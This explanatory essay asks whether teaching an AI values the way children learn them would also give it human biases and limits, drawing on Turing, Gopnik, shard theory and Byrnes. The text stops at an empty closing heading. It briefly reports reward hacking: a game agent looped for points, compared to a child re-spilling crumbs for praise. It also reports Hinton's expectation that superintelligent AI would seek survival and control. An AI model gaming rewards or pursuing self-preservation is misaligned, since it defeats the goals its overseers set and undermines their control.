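# Does learning values the human way force an AI to have human limitations?

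## Human-like ways of giving an AI values, and what counts as a human limitation

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue goals people would endorse. Some proposals copy the way people acquire values, through built-in social feelings, upbringing, and the example and approval of other people. People are the only general intelligences anyone has watched grow up, and most of them end up caring about others.

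People who learn values as children also end up with other human traits. If they see an arbitrary number before guessing the length of a river, their guess drifts towards that number, which psychologists call anchoring. Most people want to be admired, and nobody, however well taught, can read a million books. If an AI comes to care about people as a child does, must it also anchor on irrelevant numbers, crave status, or stop at human-level ability?

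A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides its choices. An agent can know what other people care about without sharing their values, as a skilled swindler may. Capability is how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are. A human-like route is any method that gives an AI values by copying part of how people acquire theirs.

### How engineers train AI systems

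Engineers build a modern AI system as a program with a vast number of settings and let a training procedure adjust them, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A poorly chosen reward can therefore teach the wrong behaviour. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how the researcher Dario Amodei rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The boat left the track for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely.

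Training on human ratings lets an engineer train an AI without writing down the reward. In a 2017 project by the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI, a simulated two-legged robot started by moving at random. A person compared pairs of video clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, which took the person about an hour, the robot was landing backflips. OpenAI then applied the method to text. Crowd-workers compare answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

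A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and gains most of its knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning then shapes how it behaves by training it on examples, instructions or ratings. So an ordinary language model already learns from what people wrote and what they approve of, even when no one has tried to make its training resemble a childhood.

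### The parts of human development that researchers copy

An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or discomfort that learning starts from, such as distress at another's pain. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants machines to have something similar, and *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his call for "maternal instincts". Hinton expects a system far more intelligent than people to want survival and control, so he thinks it would be useless to plan on keeping it in check. According to Fortune (2025), the only example he could give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby. Other researchers hope to learn how the brain's social drives work and rebuild them in software.

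Upbringing is the part of childhood in which someone chooses what the learner encounters, in what order, and with what commentary. Of the human-like ways of giving machines values, it is the oldest proposal.

Children also learn from what others do and from what others praise. Training an AI on human ratings corresponds to learning from praise. Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to learning from what others do. The system observes a person's actions, infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing, and adopts that reward as its own. Christian sees a human parallel in the psychologist Felix Warneken's finding that children of eighteen months will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. They do so years before they can pass a standard test of understanding another person's beliefs.

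An AI could also be given human-like concepts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a column summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, argues that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones, and that kindness is far more complex and dependent on context than anything inverse reinforcement learning has mastered. Concepts alone do not amount to values, since the swindler has them too, but they determine what a value is about. A system with an odd concept of harm could always avoid what it counts as harm and still hurt people.

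### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine like a child is as old as the field. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers might finish the necessary program in fifty years if they threw nothing away, but he wanted a faster method. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education, so he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

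The first child machine would probably be poor. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

The teaching would start with rewards and punishments. A punishment is any signal that makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward is any signal that makes them more likely. These definitions don't require the machine to feel anything. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Without other means of communication, the amount of information a pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A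 child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Turing therefore added "unemotional" channels, meaning language. One version of the machine would have logic built in and would store statements with their status, such as conjecture, proved theorem or the word of an authority. If its established facts included "everything that teacher says is true", the teacher's order to do its homework would also become an established fact, and the machine would be built to start the homework in response.

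Turing wanted the child machine to be intelligent, and the nearest thing to a value in his scheme is obedience. His paper also touches on human limitations. As printed, it says that "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted" in a natural way, without special coaching, from a machine prepared by teaching. The editor of *The Essential Turing*, which reprints the paper, takes "omitted" for a typographical error. The next sentence supports the editor, because Turing explains there that learnt processes "do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result". If the editor is right, Turing expected a taught machine to make mistakes, which would help it in the imitation game. But his reason applies to any learner, so it gives no ground for expecting the machine to err where people do.

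### The caregiving view

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* as president of the Association for Psychological Science, for the January/February 2023 issue of its magazine, the *Observer*. The article starts with two difficulties with the obvious plan of having computers work out what people want and help them get it. First, people are poor judges of their own goals. Gopnik would rather write than scroll through bad news, but scrolls anyway. Second, a truly intelligent system would have to set new goals when the world changes, and a system built to serve fixed goals cannot do that.

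Gopnik observes that parents have always faced this problem, since they produce autonomous, intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations and give children a protected setting in which to experiment and invent values suited to new circumstances. Gopnik distinguishes this from the social contract, the model behind most theories of morality, in which independent agents trade off their interests. A father with a helpless infant extends his own interests to include the child's rather than bargaining.

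Hinton casts the AI as the mother, while Gopnik casts it as the child. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, combines the two views by arguing that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) extends Gopnik's view and denies that human values are fixed objects that exist before care, ready to be encoded.

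Gopnik describes no procedure for training an AI through caregiving. She counts the freedom to reject inherited values as the strength of human upbringing, but that freedom is also what alignment researchers fear most in a system more capable than the people who trained it. Gopnik says that the changing goals of successive generations have, by and large, served the human community, "at least, so far".

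### Model raising

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of upbringing to language models. They object that developers first build a capable model and then try to align it, which they liken to "putting lipstick on a pig". A clever prompt can get around the resulting restrictions, and even well-meant fine-tuning can damage them. Because a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning in pretraining, they want to include values from the start of that stage, and they propose five changes to the training text.

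Ordinary pretraining makes a model a mixture of all the authors it has read, and a prompt can call up any of them. A raised model's training text should instead be written from the viewpoint of one persistent "I", so that *Moby Dick* would begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today. Facts should come as lived experience, such as a kind grandfather explaining forestry and working in lessons about stewardship. The "I" should also take part in social interaction, as a student, peer or relative in scripted dialogues, because Aydin and colleagues hold that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part rather than watching. The text should progress from simple definitions of honesty through historical cases of corruption to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law, and it should reflect the chosen values from the first word.

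Aydin and colleagues want knowledge, skills and values to become "intrinsically much harder to separate", ideally so that the model could not function without its values. They accept that such a model would be harder to adapt to new purposes, that the method would require existing language models to rewrite an immense body of text, and that it might not suffice alone. They present it as an idea to consider and report no trained model. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, add that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values it conveys. They would pair it with explicit rules, ranked by priority, that a program can test.

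Model raising is a sharp case for the question of human limitations because it aims to fuse skills with values, and the training will presumably also fuse in whatever else its stories contain. In one sample dialogue, the grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you," and the child agrees. This teaches kindness, but also a generalisation that is often false and a self-interested reason for being kind. It would be hard to remove the kindness from a fused model, as intended, and perhaps just as hard to correct the false generalisation.

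### Four kinds of human limitation

"Human limitation" covers things with quite different causes, and a human-like route might bring some and leave out others.

**Ceilings set by the brain and the lifespan.** Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces the upper limits on human performance to limited time, computation and communication. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience, with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into another. *Less is More* (2025) adds that the brain's limited energy restricts both working memory and how fast neurons operate. These limits affect how people solve a Rubik's cube. The shortest solution never takes more than 20 moves, but finding it means consulting a gigantic table, so the fastest human solvers use methods that fit in a booklet and need around 50 moves.

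These limits are separate from values, so an engineer can give an AI a human-like upbringing without giving it the limits of a human brain. Turing noted that the machine parts of 1950 ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Griffiths estimates that the language model GPT-3 trained on as many words as a person would produce by talking without a break for over 5,000 years. However, learning from a human teacher can limit an AI in a different way. Christian points out that inverse reinforcement learning is by default limited to what people can demonstrate. Learning from people's ratings loosens that limit, because a person who cannot do a backflip, or steer a robot through one, can still recognise one.

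**Errors copied from other people.** A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something irrelevant to the decision, such as the wording of the options. If a model learns to predict text written by people whose estimates lean towards the last number they saw, it will predict better if its own estimates lean the same way, so training rewards the error. Turing's rule that everything the teacher says is true would have a similar effect, except that the errors would come from one teacher instead of millions of authors.

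**Distortions produced by the drives themselves.** The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again to earn more praise. Nobody had taught her this, and greater intelligence would only have helped her do it. Christian says such cases are, mathematically, essentially identical to that of the boat circling in the harbour. The distortion is not unique to humans, so avoiding human-like methods does not protect against it. But a human drive copied into an AI may bring its own typical distortion, as when a wish for approval turns into a craving for status. A drive to care can also go wrong. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* describes Christian's worry that powerful AI might "spoil" people into passivity.

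**Value-supporting limits** are limitations without which a given value would not form or last. The long helplessness of human children may be one. Gopnik notes that human young are exceptionally needy and that people evolved an unusually wide circle of carers for them. Perhaps someone who had never depended on anyone would not learn to care about others. If so, an AI that needed nobody would lack something its upbringing relied on, and its designers would have to make it dependent on purpose.

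This last kind is the most speculative, and much depends on whether the limitation belongs to the carer or to the person receiving care. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as asymmetrical because the carer gives resources that the other person lacks. A very capable AI looking after people would fit that description without having any limitation of its own. The case for building in a limitation rests on the further claim that a carer must once have been needy.

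It takes evidence to tell what kind of limitation a bias reflects. People may anchor on a first guess because they stop adjusting it too early to save effort, in which case anchoring results from limited computation. A language model may anchor just because it copied people. The same bias would then have two causes, and a fix that works for people might not work for the model.

### Three meanings of "force"

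The claim that human-like learning forces human limitations on an AI may mean that no agent could, even in principle, have the value without the limitation. A single clear counterexample refutes this claim for that value and limitation. Relevant evidence includes theoretical arguments, artificial agents built to test the claim, and dissociations, which are cases where one trait is impaired or absent while another is intact. The question is close to settled for biological limits, since Griffiths can point to machines that learn from more than a human lifetime of experience and copy what they learn directly to one another.

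Balogh built a small test case for care. In a simulated world people get thirsty, and a program can either fetch them water or carry on with its own task, which earns it a reward. A "mother" network trains the program to judge how acceptable each action is for the person affected, and is then removed. After that, a veto rules out unacceptable actions, and the program chooses among the rest according to its own reward. Balogh proves that, under stated conditions, no increase in that reward makes the program cross the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions. In tests that also covered a second simulated world, about harmful speech, the networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh counts this as support for Hinton's claim that care and capability can be separated. The support is modest, because Balogh defined harm by hand and did not test whether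 the trained program was more capable than the "mother". It is also debatable whether the program has a value at all, because the part that chooses still learns only from its own reward, and care only restricts its options.

A weaker claim is that one particular way of learning values always brings the limitation with it. Perhaps an agent could care about people without copying their mistakes, but not if it learned to care by imitating them. Testing this means changing one factor and holding the rest steady, for example by comparing the same artificial learner with and without a social drive, or children and apes who watch the same demonstration. Animals are useful for these comparisons because they share some human drives and not others, and because people have raised a few of them almost as children. How the learning works also matters. Shard theory, for example, holds that values grow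 out of whatever reinforcement strengthens in a learner. If biases grow in the same way, the two may be hard to separate.

The weakest claim is that systems trained in human-like ways usually turn out to have human limitations. It can be tested on systems in use, by checking which biases language models show and whether their performance levels off near that of the best people. These results can mislead. If every widely used model shows anchoring bias, the cause may be the human text they all learned from, and a model raised on other material might not show it. But a proof that some agent could be free of a bias is of little practical use if the only affordable way to train one also produces the bias. Aydin and colleagues propose having existing language models write all the training text for the model they want to raise, because no one else could produce that much. Their model would then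 learn from models that had themselves learned from the unfiltered writing of millions of people.

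## Arguments about whether values and biases grow from the same learning process

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly wire in either concern for other people or the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of carrying on with something because of the money or effort already spent on it. If he is right, people must learn both the value and the bias, and engineers who copy human learning to get the concern may get the fallacy too.

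### What genes can build into a brain

Turner started from an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want an AI that cares about trees. They expect training to give it a concept of a tree, and they would like to write code that uses this concept to reward the AI for more trees. But they have to write the code before training, when the concept doesn't exist yet, and they can't predict which parts of the network will encode it.

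The same obstacle applies to genes, because a person has them before learning anything. A child learns the idea of death from experience and conversation, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one child to the next. So genes can't specify a circuit that produces fear whenever someone thinks of death. Turner also pointed to people born blind, whose brains are organized very differently from those of sighted people. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to the spot where sighted people represent other people, the circuit would connect to the wrong place in anyone born blind.

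Genes could build some simple wiring, such as a crude detector for cute faces connected to reward, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable nerves. They can also set up the brain's general learning machinery. Turner inferred that more abstract values and biases come from simple inborn circuits combined with learning. His argument applies to biases as well as values because recognising a sunk cost takes a concept about as abstract as friendship. He later estimated a chance of about 3% that genes have direct access to several thoughts of this kind.

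Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory on this foundation. In an interview on AXRP, an AI alignment podcast, Pope said that most of the brain's learning consists of predicting its next sensory input, and that rewards then strengthen whatever thinking came just before them. Over the years, he said, this leaves a person with many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. Pope compares reward to a chisel because it shapes a person's values but is not itself what the person values. Someone whose genes make sugar especially rewarding will probably come to love ice cream, although no gene specifies ice cream.

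Pope also expects a good theory of human learning to predict biases such as the sunk cost fallacy and framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes what people choose. He sees these biases as regular products of how people learn, rather than evolutionary accidents or side effects of the brain's limited computing power.

### Whether copying the process copies both

Pope wants AI systems to form values by the process that forms human ones, as far as possible, because nobody can list everything that matters about human values. On the AXRP podcast, he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures every colour more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter's copy may also have the right brush texture and smell, even if nobody thought to ask for them. He hopes that copying the process will similarly reproduce aspects of human values that nobody has thought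 to specify.

A method that reproduces features nobody asked for will reproduce bad ones as well as good ones, so anyone who relies on the painter to preserve unknown virtues should also expect some unknown defects. The sunk cost fallacy is a likely example, given Pope's own view of it.

Turner's argument shows at most that people learn both values and biases, not that the two must come together. One learning process can produce very different results from different experience. The same child could have grown up speaking Finnish or Thai. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Segall and colleagues measured the illusion in 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers of the Kalahari. They suggested that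 people learn it by growing up among buildings with square corners. If so, people who grow up in other surroundings don't acquire the distortion. The illusion is visual, though, and the sunk cost fallacy may depend less on where someone grows up.

Pope thinks values are much less sensitive to experience. He told AXRP that blind people hold much the same moral values as sighted people, even though they learn from very different sensory information. Together with the evidence from the San foragers, this suggests that changing what a learner experiences could remove a distortion without changing the learner's values. But Pope cited no study of blind people's morality, and blind children still grow up among people who talk to them and look after them. An AI's experience could differ from a sighted person's far more than a blind person's does.

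An experiment that Pope himself described shows another gap in the argument. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although everything they had experienced there was unpleasant. Pope attributes this to a built-in predictor for the taste of salt. In his account, the predictor comes to respond over a rat's life to whatever the rat associates with that taste, and a simple inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body runs short of salt.

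Genes can connect a drive to a learned concept without fixing the concept's location in advance, because they can specify a signal from which the connection forms by association. Concern for others might begin this way, from inborn responses to faces or voices, while no comparable response singles out sunk costs. Concern for others and the sunk cost bias would both still involve learning, but from different starting points, so an engineer could perhaps include one and omit the other. Whether people's social drives can be edited this way depends on how those drives work.

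Pope's view of where biases come from is also open to dispute. One critic replied that framing and anchoring look like sensible shortcuts that any computer would need to keep its picture of the world manageable. If so, learning in a human-like way doesn't cause them. An AI trained very differently from a human would take similar shortcuts if it were short of computing power, and an AI raised like a child might take fewer if it had plenty.

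Shard theory doesn't sharply distinguish values from biases, because both are influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked what sets values apart from the rest of a person's planning, Pope said the two main differences are that other people endorse them and that the person who has them does too. Someone might take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but would not want to stop being a good person. By this standard, most people would also take a pill that rid them of the sunk cost fallacy. A learner able to inspect and change itself might then drop the fallacy and keep its kindness, even if both came from the same learning process. Some cases are harder, such as the craving for status, which many people would be reluctant to give up.

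### Miller's objection from heredity

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate and that Turner had misunderstood how evolution works. Gene variants that built slightly better hearts spread, he argued, without genes having to locate or inspect a finished heart, and variants that built a better fear of death could have spread in the same way. This doesn't fully answer Turner, because a heart forms in the same place in nearly everyone, whereas the neurons that represent death depend on what a person learns. But it is a fair warning that evolution often finds solutions that engineers have trouble imagining.

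Miller's main evidence was the heritability of values, meaning the share of their variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Studies of twins and adopted children find that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, and that the household a child grows up in has surprisingly little influence on differences in these values. Miller added that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a simple reward system and learning did the rest.

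Pope told AXRP that his starting guess for any trait is an even split between genes and environment, and that genes act mainly by shaping what a person finds rewarding. Filan asked how genes that make sugar or smiles rewarding could affect how often someone prays. Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding awe feels, which would draw some people to religious gatherings more than others. This mechanism is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

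Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's drives might carry over to AI, answered the point about age. A child can't adopt a political outlook that nobody around them has mentioned, but an adult has met many outlooks and can settle on one that suits their inborn rewards. So genetic differences would show up more strongly in adults, even if people learn all their political opinions.

Heritability is weak evidence for or against a trait being hardwired. Mathematical skill is heritable, but genes are unlikely to contain a circuit for algebra, since our distant ancestors had no use for it. The number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because nearly all the variation comes from accidents, yet genes certainly build feet. Heritability also describes differences between people, so it can't explain why most people care about others at all.

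Miller's evidence counts against a careless version of the human-like route, in which an engineer copies the brain's learning rule but invents the rewards. If inborn differences affect which values people end up with, this version leaves out an important part of the process. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. If he is right, the circuitry is complicated but perhaps small enough to study, and engineers could change parts of it.

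### Birds, aircraft and ten bits

Turner also argued that people are the best available evidence about how an intelligent mind comes to care about anything. Some people really do care about others, so Turner reasoned that a complete explanation of how this happens must exist, and that researchers should look for it before speculating about imaginary machines. Several critics doubted that whatever makes people kind would still work in something far more capable.

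One critic argued that human values look stable only because humans are limited. People notice which parts of themselves stay the same and call those parts their values. If they were more intelligent and could redesign their own minds, different parts would stay the same. The critic gave the example of contraception. Before it existed, wanting sex and having children went together, and few people needed to ask which of them they valued. Once contraception separated the two, many people kept having sex but had fewer children, and in hindsight it is easy to say that this is what people had wanted all along.

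If the critic is right, a great many human values depend on human weakness, and an AI that acquired them in a human way would keep them only while it stayed weak. The contraception example supports the narrower claim that a new ability can separate two things people had always pursued together, and that nobody could have been sure beforehand which they would keep. Turner doubted that greater power over oneself would erase a person's values. He did not expect to choose a pill that made him indifferent to everything he now cares about, even if he could pick from pills that installed any values he liked and understood what each would do. People usually judge a change to their values by the values they already have. That protects them against changes they can foresee, but few people foresaw the effects of contraception.

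Another critic pointed out that people have roughly equal power and tend to treat much weaker creatures badly, and argued that someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent would probably not grow up considerate. Supporters of Turner's approach answered with the examples of loving parents, pet owners and people who refuse to eat animals. These examples show that a person can care about someone far weaker, but not that the person could have learned to care while being stronger than everyone, since every parent was once a child who was weaker than the adults around them.

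A defender of the approach compared human kindness to the flight of birds. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for aircraft that carry far more. Likewise, the limits of human kindness may be a poor guide to how far the mechanism behind it could go. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) also prefers engineering flight to copying how birds are built. He proposes measuring an AI's competence separately from how much its constraints differ from human ones, such as small memory and narrow senses, because two systems could perform equally well under very different constraints.

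The comparison with aircraft doesn't support copying the whole human process. Engineers could leave out feathers and flapping because they understood what produces lift, but nobody yet understands kindness that well. Pope uses the painting argument to recommend copying the process because people don't know which parts matter. Under the aircraft comparison, people can avoid human limits only if they do know. Turner's position is closer to the aircraft comparison, since he wants to learn the principles behind human values and use them in AI without building a scaled-up human.

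The same defender estimated how much selection separates an ordinary person from an exceptionally good one. Each bit of selection picks the better half of a group, so picking the best person out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 9.97 bits. The defender found it encouraging that so little selection makes such a large difference. If human kindness were already near its maximum, people would differ much less.

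The ten-bit figure is correct, but bits measure how rare a person is, and rarity is a poor guide to how far a trait can be pushed. Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. On that curve the one-in-a-thousand man is about 22 centimetres taller than average, and the one-in-a-million man, who takes 20 bits, is about 33 centimetres taller. The second ten bits add only half as much as the first, and no search among existing men will find one who is five metres tall. Every candidate for the kindest person in a thousand also has a human brain, a human lifespan and human-sized power, so finding that person doesn't show what would happen to kindness without those limits. It also doesn't show whether the kindest person is any less prone to anchoring.

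### What changes when the limits go

The three limits Griffiths describes, on time, computation and communication, affect how people think as well as how much they can do. His account helps predict what would happen to a human-like learner without these limits.

People have to learn to recognise a tiger from a few examples, because they would not survive thousands of encounters. They therefore depend on strong inductive biases, which are influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. No one could learn from a few examples without an inductive bias, so having one isn't a mistake in itself. Griffiths compares evolution to metalearning, a technique in which one process repeatedly adjusts a learner's starting point so that it can master each new task from little data. Evolution would be the process that adjusts the starting point, and the learner would be a person over a single lifetime.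 This fits well with the genome argument, because genes could make a child more likely to reach certain conclusions without containing any of the concepts involved.

Griffiths adds that this kind of tuning only makes sense when the learner's data are limited. An AI with unlimited data has less need for human inductive biases and could avoid some human errors. It might also draw different lessons from the same upbringing. Suppose a child sees a few kind acts and concludes, with the help of inborn leanings, that kindness matters in general. A learner without those leanings could study millions of kind acts and work out in great detail when people are kind, without becoming kind itself. In that case, removing the limit on data would remove the value as well as the errors.

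Limited computation has a different effect. With one brain to use for everything, people break large tasks into smaller goals and rely on rules of thumb. Griffiths describes this with rational metareasoning, a theory of how to decide what is worth thinking about. It selects the way of thinking, *c*, that maximises

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here *a* is an action, *x* a possible outcome, *u(x)* how good that outcome is, and *p_c(x|a)* the probability of the outcome as estimated by that way of thinking. The formula gives the expected benefit of the action that looks best after thinking, minus a penalty for the thinking. Griffiths uses the theory to explain why psychologists find people error-prone while computer scientists admire their efficiency. On this account, people rely on quick methods because their computing power is limited, and those methods also cause their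 errors.

This conflicts with Pope's expectation that the sunk cost fallacy is more than a by-product of limited computation. If Griffiths is right, such a bias should shrink when the same learner gets more computing power and uses it, but if Pope is right, it could persist because it is part of what the learner has learned. Both could be right about different biases.

The limit on communication matters most for the idea of raising an AI. Griffiths explains teaching and language partly as ways around the barrier between one brain and another. Upbringing is another way around it, since parents can't install their values directly in a child. Engineers can copy a trained AI as often as they like, so they would need to raise only one. Every copy would then share the benefits of a good upbringing, along with any mistakes in it.

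Some machines will have human limits regardless of how they learn values. Griffiths's example is a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which must act on its own and learn quickly from what it finds. Such a machine might come to think in some human ways even if nobody tried to give it human values.

### Moral rules as shortcuts

Limited computation may also explain some of morality. Contractualism is the view that moral principles are those that people with different interests would agree to through a fair process. Working out what everyone would accept takes too much thought and discussion for people to do it for every decision. According to *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), when people's choices affect others, they use a range of approximations that take less effort and make efficient use of limited resources. The paper proposes that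 AI systems also use different approximations for different situations.

Taking turns, for example, saves people from negotiating over who has the greater need each time they share something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking turns has a benefit of 90 minus 1 for the effort of thinking it through, while full deliberation has a benefit of 95 minus 10 for effort. Taking turns is better, by 89 to 85. If thinking takes a hundredth of the effort, deliberation is better, by 94.9 to 89.99. An AI with plenty of computing power would then have reason to drop the rule and work out what people would agree to.

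If the AI's underlying value is fair agreement, losing this human limitation helps it act on that value. But people often care about rules such as taking turns for their own sake. Shard theory suggests that years of praise could turn a useful habit into something a person values. An AI raised the same way might keep the rule even when it could do better. An AI that regarded every moral rule as a shortcut might abandon rules that also serve other purposes. For example, people can see whether someone has taken turns, but they can't easily check a claim to have calculated what everybody would accept.

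Even abundant computation wouldn't provide everything full deliberation needs, because what people would agree to depends on what they want, and they may not have told anyone. The paper also acknowledges that such approximations may suit alignment to virtue ethics or religious doctrine less well. A believer who thinks a rule comes from God has no reason to replace it just because thinking has become faster.

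### Separable in principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. People often cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might not be kind, but it also implies that a kind machine need not be limited to human intelligence. If the sunk cost fallacy is just a way of pursuing goals badly, the thesis gives no reason to think that kindness requires it.

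However, the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how to produce them. A mind with human kindness and no human biases may be possible, even if every practical way of training a mind to be kind also makes it biased. Similarly, an adult could in principle learn to speak a new language without an accent, but most adults who learn one never do.

Pope doubts even the claim about what is possible. He told AXRP that people arrived at the thesis by examining their own minds and by using ideas that failed to predict how modern AI would learn. He weakly suspects that no method exists for pointing an intelligent system at whatever goal one likes. If he is right, engineers' choice of learning process matters even more, because a system's goals depend on how it learned. But his criticism gives no reason to think that kindness can't be separated from the sunk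 cost fallacy.

### Humans in the service of ants

Besides the learning process and the learner's resources, the content of a value could also limit an AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. The ants stand for people, and the humans stand for an AI far more intelligent than people.

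In his first story, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters, and killing an anteater deeply satisfies them. Then the ants begin to die of a disease. The humans have never studied disease, because the ants had no concept of it and so never wanted them to. They are not especially troubled, and they keep doing their jobs well by the ants' standards while the colonies collapse. They never develop the abilities that could have saved the ants.

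Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one story they enjoy killing anteaters, so they set up huge anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies. In other stories Conitzer restricts the humans to prevent this. In one, they may study disease in their free time but still perform only the old tasks. In another, they may give the ants information, but the ants can't understand infection. In a third, they may act on their discoveries, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a medicine.

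In these later stories the humans' understanding grows without trouble, but restrictions limit what they may do for the ants. The restrictions exist because nobody can be sure what the humans would do without them. In another story, the humans treat the anthill and everything else the ants care about as sacred but may otherwise do as they please. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. Serving a much simpler creature doesn't stop them from becoming enormously capable, although the ants can never move to another planet because that would mean altering the anthill.

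Conitzer doesn't consider any of his scenarios completely satisfactory, and he assumes that each kind of alignment could be achieved. Because the scenarios are invented, they can't show how a real AI would turn out, but they do suggest that a designer should worry about how narrowly a value is defined. An AI that learned from people to care about human health could discover medicines nobody has imagined, whereas one that learned to care about doing what good doctors do might not go beyond what those doctors already do.

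## Whether human social drives can be copied without their flaws

An engineer who wants an AI to learn values from human-like rewards has to decide which rewards to build in. Byrnes has spent years trying to work out which inborn drives lead people to care about each other. He thinks an AI could probably have compassion without spite. Separating the desire to be honest from the desire to be admired would be harder, because in his account both grow from the same drive.

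### A learning system and a steering system

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings, like an untrained neural network, and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the circuits in detail. It supplies innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for food when hungry. In reinforcement learning terms, the Steering Subsystem computes the reward and the Learning Subsystem learns how to get it.

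Byrnes believes that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these inborn rewards. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, he writes that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also mentions small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression, and expects people to have similar ones.

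The MuZero example shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that compassion needs a reward of its own. A child might learn to be kind because kind children get more sweets. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so the child would lose interest in kindness once the sweets stopped. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found a result that seems to conflict with this. They linked another person's happiness to a reward for the participants, who came to care more about that person and kept caring after the rewards ended. But an experiment is short compared with a childhood, so the caring might have faded with more time. The participants may also have come to see the person as a friend, and in Byrnes's theory a friend's happiness is rewarding in itself.

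Researchers disagree about how much of the brain starts from scratch. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as an ally and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's division of the brain. Byrnes also rejects the idea that evolution gave the cortex a head start, as pretraining does for a language model, so he disagrees with Griffiths, who compares evolution to a process that tunes a learner's starting point. If Byrnes is right, the inborn part of human values is a set of rewards, but if Pinker is right, engineers may also have to copy specialised machinery in the cortex.

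Byrnes's answer to Turner's problem about genes and learned concepts resembles Pope's account of the salt-deprived rats. Byrnes proposes that the steering system has simple detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that a predictor trained on their signals later responds when someone merely thinks of a friend. Fear of spiders needs a similar arrangement, because if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes.

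### Why a loving family isn't enough

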